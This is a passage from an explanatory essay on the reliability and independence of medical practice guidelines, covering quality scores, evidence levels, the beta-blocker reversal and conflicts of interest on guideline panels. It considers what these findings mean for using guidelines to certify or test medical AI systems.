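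Seven societies gave their panels more independence. In three, a separate committee approved the guideline. Two asked the board to confirm only that the panel had followed the agreed method, and one allowed edits only where most of the evidence supported them. In the seventh, the board reviewed guidelines but did not have to approve them. WHO combines the first two approaches, with a committee that includes outside experts approving its guidelines and judging the method. Most societies would give up little except control by adopting arrangements like these. A society that certified AI systems would also need to decide how independent its panels should be before it received its first application.

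### Scoring the guidelines

Roberto Grilli and colleagues published the best-known early survey of specialty societies' guidelines in *The Lancet* in 2000. They checked whether each of 431 guidelines issued between 1988 and 1998 described the kinds of people who took part, described the search for research, and explicitly graded the strength of its recommendations. Eighty-eight per cent gave no information about the search, and only 5% met all three of these basic criteria.

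Researchers now mostly use a longer checklist called AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation). Two or more people rate a guideline from 1 to 7 on 23 items in six domains. *Synthesis of clinical practice guidelines and recommendations for breast cancer survivorship care* gives the formula that turns the ratings for each domain into a percentage:

domain score = (points given − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total) × 100

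The editorial independence domain, for example, has one item on whether the funder's views influenced the content and another on whether the group recorded and dealt with its members' competing interests. With two raters, the total can range from 4 to 28, so a guideline that gets 14 points scores (14 − 4) ÷ (28 − 4), or 42%.

*The quality of clinical practice guidelines over the last two decades* (Alonso-Coello, Irfan and colleagues, 2010) gathered scores from 42 reviews of 626 guidelines from 1980 to 2007. A recent large review, *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* (2026), covers 227 rehabilitation guidelines.

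| Domain | Items | What raters look for | Mean score, Alonso-Coello and colleagues | Mean score, rehabilitation (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | Clear aims, questions and patients | 64% | 73% |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | The right professions, and patients' views | 35% | 52% |
| Rigour of development | 8 | Systematic search and sound use of evidence | 43% | 49% |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Specific, easily found recommendations | 60% | 73% |
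| Applicability | 4 | Help with putting the advice into practice | 22% | 36% |
| Editorial independence | 2 | Freedom from funders and competing interests | 30% | 47% |

The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the earlier reviews used the original version of the checklist and the later one covers a single field. Still, in both sets, panels do well at stating what a guideline is about and writing clearly, but much worse on the parts that give readers reason to trust it.

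Alonso-Coello and colleagues found that scores had improved significantly over time in every domain except editorial independence. *Advancing guideline quality through country-wide and regional quality assessment of CPGs* (Mc Allister, Florez and colleagues, 2023) combined 57 studies of 2,918 guidelines and found that no region of the world averaged more than about 46% for editorial independence. Scores also varied widely between individual guidelines. Among the rehabilitation guidelines, the standard deviation for editorial independence was 28 points, so scores of 20% and 75% were both fairly ordinary.

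Overall verdicts deserve more caution than the domain scores. The rehabilitation review classed 86% of its guidelines as low quality, while appraisers in the 2010 review recommended 62% of the guidelines that received an overall assessment, some with provisos. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that guidelines have got worse. Mc Allister and colleagues found that 24 studies had altered the checklist's overall rating, in 12 different ways, and the same guideline can be rated good or bad depending on the cut-off a team invents.

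The checklist also depends on what a guideline reports. The National Academies' committee found guidelines from the American College of Physicians and the US Preventive Services Task Force that a national database listed as "Not stated" for conflicts of interest, although both groups had a process for managing such conflicts. Some low scores for independence may therefore reflect poor record-keeping. Conversely, a panel can document every step and still give bad advice if the trials it relied on were wrong.

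In *Factors Associated with the Quality and Transparency of National Guidelines*, government-led guidelines scored 22–43% better than those of medical societies in every domain. Governments can more easily pay for systematic reviews, which may explain part of the gap. But government bodies are also vulnerable to outside pressure, and back surgeons nearly got one American agency closed.

### How little rests on the best evidence

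A panel with an excellent method may still find that nobody has done the trials it needs. This is common even in cardiology, a well-funded field with many large trials.

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, which write joint guidelines, and the ESC rate each recommendation by class and level instead of using GRADE's ratings. The class shows how firmly the panel supports the recommendation. Class I means that doctors should do something, class II covers degrees of doubt, and class III means that they should not do it. The level describes the evidence. Level A requires several randomised trials or one large one, level B requires a single trial or observational studies, and level C requires only expert opinion.

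Tricoci and colleagues (2009), in *Scientific evidence underlying the ACC/AHA clinical practice guidelines*, counted 2,711 recommendations in the 16 current American guidelines that reported levels of evidence. Only 314 of them, or 12%, had level A evidence, and 1,246 had level C. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, repeated the count for American and European guidelines. Level A evidence supported 8.5% of 2,930 American recommendations and 14.2% of 3,399 European ones. Even among American class I recommendations, which cover actions doctors should take, the figure was 14.2%. Across all classes, the American figure ranged from 2.0% for valve and congenital heart disease to 14.5% for general cardiology.

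The lack of progress may be partly because panels now answer more questions. Tricoci and colleagues found that the number of recommendations had grown by 48% between the first and current versions of the guidelines they could compare, with the largest increase in class II. Adding uncertain recommendations would lower the share at level A even if new trials kept appearing. But Fanaroff and colleagues found that 10 of 16 American guidelines also had fewer level A recommendations in absolute terms than their previous versions.

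The European advantage may partly reflect how the panels graded the evidence. On the 17 topics that both sides covered, 13.3% of European recommendations had level A against 7.5% of American ones, although the panels could draw on much the same research. *Rigour of Development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, rated the European guidelines lower for rigour, with an average of 24 points out of a maximum of 56, against 36 for the American ones. It found no improvement on either side over the 12 years, and 46% of all recommendations rested on expert opinion alone.

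Cardiology is not unusual in this. According to AusDoc's *Major clinical guidelines 'relying on weak evidence'*, only 18% of 748 recommendations in ten major Australian guidelines rested on the highest level of evidence.

A recommendation with weak evidence can still be right, and no one needs a randomised trial to show that a doctor should ask about chest pain. Recommendations labelled "expert opinion" can also rest on some real research. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 907 recommendations with this label and found that panels most often cited studies of a somewhat different question. In 91% of cases, though, the panel gave no reason for using the label, so a reader could not tell an informed extrapolation from a habit. This seriously limits guidelines as a source of reference answers for AI. A test-writer who accepted only level A recommendations from the American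 guidelines of 2019 would have had 248 for the whole of cardiology.

### How quickly advice goes out of date

Paul Shekelle and colleagues estimated in *JAMA* in 2001 that half of the guidelines from an American federal agency were out of date after 5.8 years. They asked experts whether new research had made any of 17 guidelines out of date, and suggested that sponsors reassess guidelines every three years. The main American database similarly accepted only guidelines that a sponsor had adopted within the previous five years.

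A 2014 study, also in *JAMA*, followed 619 class I recommendations from American cardiology guidelines into the next edition. Panels kept about 80% of them and downgraded, reversed or dropped the rest. Recommendations with weaker evidence were significantly more likely to change, according to EBSCO's *Expert opinion and low-quality evidence still drive many strong recommendations in cardiology*. Since most recommendations have weaker evidence, this affects a large part of any guideline.

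Societies do not always keep their guidelines up to date. When Fanaroff and colleagues collected the guidelines that counted as current in February 2019, the oldest American one dated from 2008 and the oldest European one from 2003. An ESC panel also spends two years writing a guideline, so some of the evidence is already old by publication. One response is "living" guidelines, which a panel revises piece by piece as research appears. The American heart organisations' *2026 Guideline Methodology Manual* has a section on them. AI models change far faster than any of these schedules allow.

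### Beta-blockers before surgery

New evidence usually weakens a recommendation gradually. The recommendation to give beta-blockers before surgery lost its main support all at once, but the European Society of Cardiology still took more than two and a half years to change its advice.

In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) gave a class I recommendation to starting beta-blockers in patients with heart disease who were about to have high-risk surgery. The recommendation was based mainly on two of the DECREASE trials, led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans. Poldermans also chaired the committee that drafted the guideline (Journal Watch, 2013). In 2011 a misconduct scandal discredited the trials. Investigators found problems ranging from missing consent forms to invented data, according to *Perioperative Beta-Blockade* (Vaishnava, Chopra and Eagle, 2014).

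Researchers at Imperial College London then pooled the nine trials that remained, which covered 10,529 patients. The NHS's *Meta analysis of secure randomised controlled trials* summarises their 2013 paper, which found that starting a beta-blocker raised the risk of death by 27% (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%). The researchers asked the ESC to retract its advice without further delay. Cole and Francis (2014), in *Perioperative β blockade*, record that the advice stayed at class I until 31 July 2014.

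The ESC had some arguments on its side. In *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014) it summarised an editorial in its journal, which argued that one trial, POISE, dominated the new analysis. POISE supplied 8,351 of the 10,529 patients, and its doctors gave a very high dose of a beta-blocker just before surgery, which the ESC had never recommended. The editorial also pointed to American hospital records in which patients on beta-blockers did better. Vaishnava and colleagues put the reduction in deaths at 27% among patients with at least two risk factors. But doctors in those hospitals had chosen who got the drug, so the patients who took it may have differed from those who did not.

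These are good reasons to doubt that beta-blockers were killing people at the doses the ESC advised, but not to keep a class I recommendation. The ESC's own definition of class I requires evidence or general agreement that a treatment works, and by 2013 there was neither. The ESC could have lowered the class without claiming that the drugs were harmful.

The argument over the number of deaths made a calm correction harder. In 2013 the Imperial group estimated that the guideline might have caused up to 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom (Hawkes, 2013, *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*). Darrel Francis, who led the group, told NEJM that nobody could reliably assess the extent of the damage. In January 2014 he and Graham Cole nevertheless published a figure of 800,000 deaths for Europe in the ESC's own journal. The journal took the article down in less than 48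 hours, and its editor explained that the article needed review (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Les bêtabloquants en préopératoire font encore polémique*).

The European figure amounts to 160,000 deaths a year for five years. Vaishnava and colleagues start from about 760,000 deaths a year after non-cardiac surgery. If every patient had started a beta-blocker and the drug raised mortality by 27%, it would account for 0.27 ÷ 1.27, or 21%, of those deaths, which is about 160,000. Replacing 27% with the two ends of the confidence interval gives about 7,500 and 285,000. If the increase was 27% but only a quarter of patients had started the drug, the estimate would fall to about 48,000. Doctors often do not follow guidelines, as Vaishnava and colleagues pointed out, and this one covered only some surgical patients. The 160,000 is therefore almost certainly too high, and the true number could be close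 to zero.

By February 2014 the ESC and the two American heart organisations had said jointly that doctors should not start beta-blockers routinely and should decide case by case, but the guideline still contained the class I recommendation. An AI system that gave the newer advice that spring would have lost marks on any test that took its answers from the guideline.

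## How common are conflicts of interest on guideline panels?

Don Poldermans had a stake in the European beta-blocker advice because he had led the main trials. Researchers have more often counted financial ties to drug and device companies. In the published studies, a little under half of guideline authors have such ties. In the United States, where a public database makes it possible to check these ties, the figure is closer to three-quarters.

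How common conflicts of interest appear to be depends on what researchers count. Panel members declare some ties and leave out others, and companies also pay the societies that publish the guidelines.

### What panel members declare

*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Tabatabavakili et al., 2021) reviewed 37 studies covering 14,764 guideline authors, 45% of whom had at least one financial conflict. More authors received general payments, such as consulting fees, speaking fees and meals, than research funding (39% against 29%). Authors in cancer, neurology and gastroenterology had the most ties.

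The share of authors with a conflict varied widely around the average, from 6% in one study to 100% in another. In the eight studies that gave dollar amounts, the average per author ranged from $578 to $242,300.

The 45% is probably too low, because only ten of the 37 studies had data on undisclosed payments. In those ten, 32% of authors had received such payments. The two percentages can't be added together, because the same author can declare payments from one company and omit those from another.

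For a long time, many guidelines had no declarations of interest. *Nondisclosure of Financial Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Bastian, 2016) discusses a survey of 290 guidelines from 2012, of which only 51% contained disclosure statements for committee members. Surveys from 2004 and 2010 had found much the same. The Danish study *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found a statement in just one of 45 guidelines, although 135 of the 254 authors had ties to companies. Statements are now much more common, at least in the United States, so the main question has become whether they are complete.

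### Checking declarations against Open Payments

American law requires drug and device companies to report what they give to doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. The database goes back to August 2013 and covers anything worth more than $10, from a lunch to a research grant.

Mooghali, Glick and colleagues (2023), in *Financial conflicts of interest among US physician authors*, used the database to check 20 guidelines from 2020, each from a different American specialty society. They noted every tie to industry that the authors had declared, then looked up each author, confirmed the match by name, specialty and location, and collected three years of payments. They counted a payment as disclosed if the author's declaration named the company that made it. They dropped 101 of the 371 authors because the database at that time covered only doctors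 in the United States.

Of the 270 who remained, 101 (37%) had declared a tie, but 199 (74%) had received payments. Among the 169 who declared nothing, 101 had taken money or hospitality from a company. Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, found a similar pattern in ophthalmology, where 54% of 149 guideline authors who declared nothing had payments in the database.

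Panel chairs did no better than ordinary members. Seven of the 22 chairs in Mooghali and colleagues' sample declared a tie, but 18 had received payments. Authors with ties were in the minority on only five of the 20 panels.

Some of this reflects how common company payments are among American doctors. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) cites a count in which 57% of eligible American doctors received at least one payment between 2013 and 2022. But 74% of guideline authors received one in only three years, so they seem to have closer ties to companies than the average doctor. One likely reason is that companies and societies both want the best-known specialists.

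The same check would probably not work for AI. Open Payments covers companies that make drugs and devices, and a firm that makes only a general-purpose chatbot would have no obvious duty to report what it pays doctors. Nobody could look up the physicians who write and grade OpenAI's tests the way Mooghali and colleagues looked up guideline authors.

### How serious are the omissions?

Mooghali and colleagues classed only 72 of the 270 authors (27%) as having made an accurate declaration, and 68 of those had nothing to declare. This figure makes the authors look somewhat worse than they were, because the "inaccurate" group includes 14 people who left nothing out but had declared ties that were missing from the Open Payments database. Of the 101 authors who declared any ties, 74 had listed at least one that the researchers could not find there. Either Open Payments is incomplete or these authors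 declared more than they needed to.

Authors could also follow their society's rules and still appear to have left out payments. The researchers looked back 36 months, but seven of the 20 societies asked only about the past 12 months and another seven about the past 24. When the researchers applied each society's own period, the share of authors with missing payments fell from 68% to 59%, so the difference in periods explains only a small part of the problem.

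The undisclosed amounts varied widely. Among authors who had received payments, a quarter had left out $227 or less, which could easily be a few meals they forgot to report. Half had left out more than about $4,200, and a quarter more than $62,500. Most of the undisclosed money, about $20 million of $24 million, was research funding that companies had paid to an institution. An author might not think of that as personal income, but many conflict-of-interest policies cover it.

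A fairer test is whether authors broke their own panel's rules. *Pharmaceutical company payments to authors of the Japanese guidelines* applied this test to a 2019 guideline on high blood pressure. Drug companies had paid 171 of its 198 authors (86%). The panel's rules required only 74 authors to disclose anything, and 27 of them (36%) failed to do so. The rules were also lax, since at least 97 authors who had taken company money did not have to disclose it.

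Payments also differ in how closely they relate to a guideline. Mooghali and colleagues counted money from any drug or device company, even if the panel wasn't discussing any of its products. *Disclosed and Undisclosed Conflicts of Interest in US Guidelines*, by Bianconi, Fiore and colleagues, counted only payments from companies involved in preventing or treating obesity. Even on this narrower count, 80 (55%) of the 145 people who wrote five American obesity guidelines had received payments, and 33 of the 80 had declared no competing interests.

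Bianconi and colleagues suggest that some payments may have gone undisclosed because societies and journals disagree about which ones an author should declare. This is a reasonable explanation for the 22 authors whose undisclosed payments came to less than $10,000, but it is less convincing for the other 11, who had received at least $10,000 from companies in the field their guideline covered.

### Money paid to the society

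Even complete personal declarations would not reveal organisational conflicts. In a 2020 study, summarised in Hospital News' *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in Canadian clinical guidelines on medications*, Katharine Elder, Brett Thombs and colleagues looked for these conflicts in 21 Canadian medication guidelines. Nine of the guidelines came from professional societies, nine from groups devoted to a disease or condition, and three from government-supported organisations. The researchers checked whether each guideline mentioned industry funding, then searched the organisation's website for its sponsors.

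The three government-supported organisations reported no industry funding, and none of their panel members declared a financial conflict. Of the other 18 organisations, 15 named their funders online, and 14 of those took money from industry. Each of the 14 had at least one sponsor that made a drug its guideline recommended, or another drug of the same class. None of the 14 mentioned the sponsorship in the guideline. Some stated that they had paid for the work themselves, which may have been true, but they did not say where their money came from.

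Three government-supported organisations are too few to prove that public funding solves the problem. The researchers also declared an interest of their own. Thombs chaired the task force that had produced one of the three government-supported guidelines, two co-authors held senior posts there, and Elder used to work for it. These ties do not change what was on the sponsors' lists, but they may have made the researchers more sympathetic to public funding.

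They also chose guidelines that recommend drugs, where drug companies have the most reason to provide funding. *Evaluating conflict-of-interest governance among Canadian medical societies using a novel assessment tool* (Rickard and Lexchin, 2026) cites an earlier count in which 35% of 65 Canadian medical societies accepted drug company sponsorship for their activities. The near-universal funding that Elder and colleagues found may therefore be typical of organisations that give advice on drugs, but much less typical of medical societies in general.

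Rickard and Lexchin also searched the websites of 68 Canadian societies for conflict-of-interest policies. Only 33 had published one of any kind. Eight had a policy covering guidelines, and three had one covering outside funding of the society itself. Other societies may have unpublished rules, but a patient or hospital could not use those to judge a society's independence.

Societies in other countries also take large sums. Drug companies paid Japan's 15 internal medicine subspecialty societies $86.2 million between 2017 and 2021, according to *Financial Relationships Between Pharmaceutical Companies and Internal Medicine Societies* (Murayama, Higuchi and Senoo, 2024). The median society received almost $1 million a year. About three-quarters of the money was for conferences and seminars, including booths, advertisements and sessions on the companies' own products. Britain's 16 medical royal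 colleges received far less, about $11 million from 2015 to 2022. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research, has put industry's share of the European Society of Cardiology's annual budget at almost 80%.

### Money paid to its leaders

Companies also pay the people who run these societies. Board members rarely write guidelines, but in most American specialty societies that produce them, the board or a similar body has to approve the content. In *Financial ties between leaders of influential US professional medical associations and industry*, Moynihan, Albarqouni and colleagues (2020) searched Open Payments for 328 leaders of ten associations. They counted payments from the year of leadership, the four years before it and the year after.

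The researchers found that 235 leaders (72%) had received payments. These totaled almost $130 million, excluding one leader with $240 million, whom the researchers left out as an extreme case. The median for leaders with ties was $31,805. The results for five of the ten associations show how much the type of payment matters.

| Association | Leaders with ties | Median per leader with ties | General payments, all leaders | Research payments, all leaders |
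|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society of Clinical Oncology | 80% | $518,092 | $1.5 million | $54.1 million |
| American College of Cardiology | 88% | $49,143 | $2.0 million | $21.0 million |
| North American Spine Society | 75% | $24,521 | $9.5 million | $1.0 million |
| American College of Physicians | 61% | $404 | $0.4 million | $0.2 million |
| American Psychiatric Association | 37% | $212 | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |

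The cancer doctors have by far the highest median, but about 97% of their money was for research. When a company funds a trial at a university, Open Payments lists the money under the name of the doctor who leads it, even though it may pay for study staff and participants. A cancer specialist could have $500,000 listed under their name and have kept none of it. Speaking and consulting fees go to the doctor personally.

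The spine surgeons show the opposite pattern, with almost 90% of their money in general payments, which include royalties as well as fees. This came to an average of nearly $400,000 per leader with ties, but the median was about $7,900, so a few people must have received most of the money.

Research funding can still create a conflict, because a doctor may need the next grant to keep a team employed. But this pressure differs from that of a speaking fee, and a single total doesn't separate the two. Simple percentages can also mislead, because a leader with ties counts the same whatever the amount received. One board member of the American College of Physicians had received $147 over four years, including $18 for food and drink, while a board member of the oncology society had received $2.4 million over six.

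Moynihan and colleagues call for societies and guideline writers to give up industry money. The low figures for the physicians and psychiatrists support their argument that this is feasible, at least for leaders. But the people who do a society's technical work may have closer ties to industry than its board does. According to Lexchin, 55 of the 92 American doctors who worked on the latest edition of the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders had received payments from industry.

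### The American Academy of Pediatrics

The American Academy of Pediatrics, with some 67,000 members, is now in a political dispute over such payments. In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, suggested that its vaccine advice might be a "pay-to-play scheme" for drug companies. Undark's *A Question of Conflicts at America's Top Pediatrician Association*, published that September, examined what the Academy tells its readers about money.

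The Academy had just issued draft advice on Covid-19 vaccines, with a statement that the authors had no potential conflicts to disclose. Undark found that at least nine of the 16 members of the responsible committee had received payments, research funding or hospitality from vaccine makers. Five had ties to companies that sell Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. After Undark asked about this, the Academy explained in a note added to the draft that two members with ties to those companies had taken no part in the work, and that it had judged the other members' disclosures irrelevant.

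If the note is accurate, the Academy had dealt with at least two of the conflicts by recusal, and its failure was not telling readers. Undark's count also doesn't show that the advice was wrong, since the nine members might have given the same advice without any financial ties to companies.

The Academy's 2023 guideline on childhood obesity was the first to recommend offering weight-loss drugs to children aged 12 and over. In *Caution is prescribed for American Academy of Paediatrics’ guidelines* (2025), Lisa Bero and three colleagues found that the Academy had accepted about $2 million since 2012 from companies developing GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes semaglutide. Lin (2025), in *Do Pharmaceutical Conflicts of Interest Compromise the AAP Guideline on Childhood Obesity?*, adds that three authors of the guideline and one author of its evidence review had each received between $2,750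 and $46,000 from drug companies. The guideline mentioned none of these payments. The payments alone do not show whether the money affected the recommendation.

The Academy told Undark that corporate funding made up about 4% of its revenue in the year to June 2025, and that it does not use this money to develop policy. Del Monte, its chief executive, has also said that less than 4% comes from industry, and pointed out that the Academy publishes its financial statements. If these figures are right, the Academy depends on companies far less than many other societies do, and could probably manage without their money.

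But this reply is about the society's budget, while most of Undark's findings were about the people who write its recommendations. A society could take no money from industry and still appoint a panel of paid industry consultants. The claim that corporate money does not fund policy is also hard to test, because a donation towards one activity frees membership fees for another. Donations can also buy some attention, even at 4% of revenue. Companies that give $50,000 or more, including Pfizer, Merck, Moderna and Sanofi, qualify for an annual "Corporate Summit" at the Academy's headquarters.

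The Academy also objected, fairly, that Open Payments records often lack context and that nobody independently verifies them. It says it asks its authors for details the database may lack, such as which product a research grant is for. But the Academy did not let Undark see its conflict-of-interest policy, and its deliberations are closed, so outsiders have to rely on Open Payments despite its limitations.

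Poor disclosure has made the Academy easier to attack, whether or not the money influenced its advice. In August 2026 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas and a Republican candidate for the US Senate, opened an investigation into its vaccine recommendations and the financial incentives that might be behind them, according to KTRH's *Paxton Launches Investigation Into AAP Over Vaccine Recommendations* (2026).

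Donors other than drug companies could also create conflicts. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *current partners* page lists Google among its ten largest donors since January 2022, along with AT&T and two makers of infant formula. If Google asked the Academy to validate a chatbot that advises parents, the Academy would have an organisational conflict from the start. Searching Open Payments for the paediatricians on the panel would not reveal it.

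## Do conflicts of interest change what panels recommend?

Conflicts of interest probably make panels somewhat more favourable to drugs and devices. The evidence is better for FDA votes than for clinical guidelines. None of it is experimental, because researchers can't randomly assign doctors to receive consulting fees. They have to compare panels, documents or votes that may also differ in other ways.

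### The pooled evidence

In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020), Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of documents written with and without conflicts of interest, and obtained unpublished data for 11 of them. Besides clinical guidelines, the studies covered opinion pieces, narrative reviews (which summarise research without a systematic search) and reports from the advisory committees that help regulators such as the FDA decide whether to approve a product.

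The relative risk for each type of document is the share of conflicted documents that favoured a drug or device, divided by the share of unconflicted documents that did. A figure above 1 means conflicted documents were favourable more often. The last column of the table gives the number of conflicted documents someone would have to read, instead of unconflicted ones, to find one extra favourable recommendation.

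| Document | Number pooled | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Documents per extra favourable recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) | 2.3 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) | 8.3 |
| All four | 1,456 | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) | 7.1 |

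If 50 of 100 unconflicted guidelines recommend a drug, a relative risk of 1.26 means that 63 of 100 conflicted guidelines would do so. The confidence interval runs from about 47 to about 85, so conflicted panels could be slightly less likely to recommend a drug or much more likely. I chose 50 for convenience, but the 9.1 in the table implies that the true figure was nearer 42 in 100 (1 ÷ (9.1 × 0.26)), which would become 53 among conflicted guidelines.

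Interpretations of the same results differ. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* takes the interval for guidelines to mean that the influence of conflicts remains uncertain. Nejstgaard and colleagues conclude that an association exists, because the results for all four types of document are in the same direction and the combined result is statistically significant. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a summary of the same review, advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on authors without financial conflicts. The combined result is a good reason to think that conflicts affect recommendations in at least some types of document. But Nejstgaard and colleagues added that analysis after planning the others, and guidelines make up only 86 of its 1,456 documents, so it is weak evidence about guidelines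 in particular.

The underlying studies are also weak. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated only one of the 21 as adequate on all their criteria. Fifteen compared documents that differed in more than their conflicts, for instance by covering different cancer drugs. Eleven relied entirely on what authors had disclosed. Many authors leave payments out, so some of the "unconflicted" documents probably had conflicted authors, which may have hidden part of the effect.

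Company money can also influence a guideline through the research the panel relies on, even when the panel itself has no ties to industry. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite a review in which industry-funded studies, mostly trials, were 1.34 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions. The figure was 1.98 for systematic reviews that had industry funding or authors with conflicts of interest.

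### Votes at the FDA

The FDA's advisory committees are easier to study than guideline panels because their members vote on particular products and researchers can see how each member voted. Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled 17,816 of these votes and found that members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval (1.07 to 1.21). If half of the unconflicted members voted yes, about 57% of the conflicted ones would. This estimate is smaller than the one for guidelines but much more precise.

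The kind of tie seems to matter a great deal. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes from 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If members without ties split evenly, these ratios would mean that 60% and 83% voted yes, respectively. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote noticeably differently from members with none. A doctor who advises one AI developer and none of its rivals is in a similar position to the members who sat on one company's advisory board.

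These biases may rarely have decided a vote. The National Academies' committee cites a 2006 study of 221 FDA meetings in which 28% of members had conflicts, but removing their votes would not have changed any meeting's outcome. The small effect on the vote count helps to explain this. A committee of 12 would have three or four conflicted members, and if each were seven percentage points more likely to vote yes, they would add about a quarter of a vote. On a guideline panel of 20 with 15 conflicted members, the same bias would add about one vote, which could change a close result, particularly where a recommendation needs 75% support.

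This calculation leaves out persuasion. A respected specialist who speaks first may change several votes without casting an unusual one, and counting votes by whether members had conflicts would miss that influence. The data on conflicts are also limited because the FDA identifies them from a form that members fill in themselves, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026).

In the most recent review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand examined 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts affect members' votes. The pattern was much stronger among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where speakers with financial conflicts had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Part of that gap may come from who decides to speak, because a patient who has done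 well on a drug is more likely both to praise it and to know the company.

### One panel that published its votes

Guideline panels seldom publish how each group of members voted. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* (Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues, 2023) reports these votes for a Japanese guideline on gout and high uric acid. The panel's rules barred eight of its 26 members from voting because companies had paid them more than 500,000 yen. As an experiment, the researchers asked those eight to vote anyway on whether doctors should give drugs that lower uric acid to three groups of patients.

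For patients with kidney disease, 17 of the 18 eligible voters and seven of the eight conflicted members conditionally supported the drugs. Nearly everyone opposed them for patients with high blood pressure or heart failure, and the conflicted members were, if anything, stricter. Three of the eight conflicted members voted firmly against the drugs for high blood pressure and four for heart failure, compared with two of the 18 eligible voters in each case.

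This is evidence that a consulting fee does not always influence a vote, but there are other plausible explanations. The eight knew that their votes would be analysed but not counted, which gave them a good reason to look strict, as Hisatome and colleagues acknowledge. The rules also let them join the discussion, so they could already have influenced the other 18. Three of the study's ten authors also declared payments from drug companies.

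### Why cause is hard to establish

A company has little reason to pay a doctor who dislikes its product. An editorial quoted by WRVO (2011) pointed out that companies have "every motive to encourage potential guideline panelists" to see a product favourably. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, written by critics of the society's Lyme advice, quotes a pharmaceutical marketing textbook's advice to find influential doctors who can, among other things, "help draft treatment guidelines". If companies choose doctors who already agree with them, the panellists they pay will vote for their drugs even if the money changes nobody's mind.

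David Kahn, a psychiatrist who had written several industry-sponsored guidelines, similarly said in California Healthline's *Many Authors of Prescription Drug Guidelines Have Financial Ties to Medications* that people could sometimes guess a guideline's conclusions beforehand, and that companies paid to promote the good news. This defence answers the charge of bribery, but money that only rewards existing opinions can still tilt a panel. A doctor who favours a drug gets research grants and invitations to speak, becomes better known as a result, and is then a natural choice for the panel, while an equally able sceptic stays obscure.

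Conflicts are also more common in fields with effective drugs. When a treatment works, companies pay for more research on it and more specialists have ties to them, but panels also recommend it because it works. Suppose that panels in one field favour 80% of the drugs they consider and panels in another favour 40%, and that conflicts make no difference in either. If 80 of 100 conflicted guidelines come from the first field, 72 of the 100 will be favourable (64 + 8). If only 20 of 100 unconflicted guidelines come from that field, 48 will be favourable (16 + 32). The relative risk would be 1.5, higher than the real estimate for guidelines, even though conflicts had not biased any recommendations.

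When advisers support almost every drug, a study can wrongly suggest that conflicts of interest make no difference. *Characteristics of clinician input in Canadian funding decisions for cancer drugs* (Jenei and Meyers, 2023) examined the advice that groups of doctors and pharmacists gave on 48 cancer drugs. The groups supported public funding for 46 of them (96%), including 12 that the national agency had turned down. Individual advisers declared conflicts in 67% of their submissions. The study found no significant link between conflicts and support for drugs with smaller benefits, but support hardly varied, so there was little for conflicts to explain. Doctors may also have supported the drugs because they wanted as many options as possible for their patients.

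The best way around these problems is to compare two panels that considered the same disease at about the same time. *Conflicts of Interest and Clinical Recommendations* (George, Vesely and Woolf, 2014) did this for immune thrombocytopenia, a disorder in which the immune system destroys the platelets that help blood to clot. Companies that made treatments for the disease supported one guideline, and 16 of its panellists (73%) had ties to drug companies. The American Society of Hematology sponsored the other, and chose panellists without conflicts who knew how to treat the disease and how to develop guidelines. The company-supported guideline gave stronger recommendations for drugs made by companies that had supported it or its panellists.

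This rules out the explanation that one panel had better drugs to consider. It does not isolate the effect of money, because the panels also assessed evidence differently and the society's panel had more methodological expertise. Still, the panel without conflicts came from a specialty society, so this is some of the best evidence that a society can keep company money from influencing its judgements. A written rule does not guarantee this, though. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that 25 of the 41 organisations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts had published a guideline for which most panel members disclosed ties to companies.

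Together, the studies make a moderate bias more likely than none. There are enough FDA votes to rule out chance, and the comparison of two guidelines addresses the most obvious confounder. The size of the bias on an ordinary guideline panel is unknown.

### Deciding who counts as ill

Panels also set the thresholds for diagnosing diseases, which can matter more to a company than any single recommendation. If a panel lowers the threshold for high blood pressure, millions more people may become potential customers.

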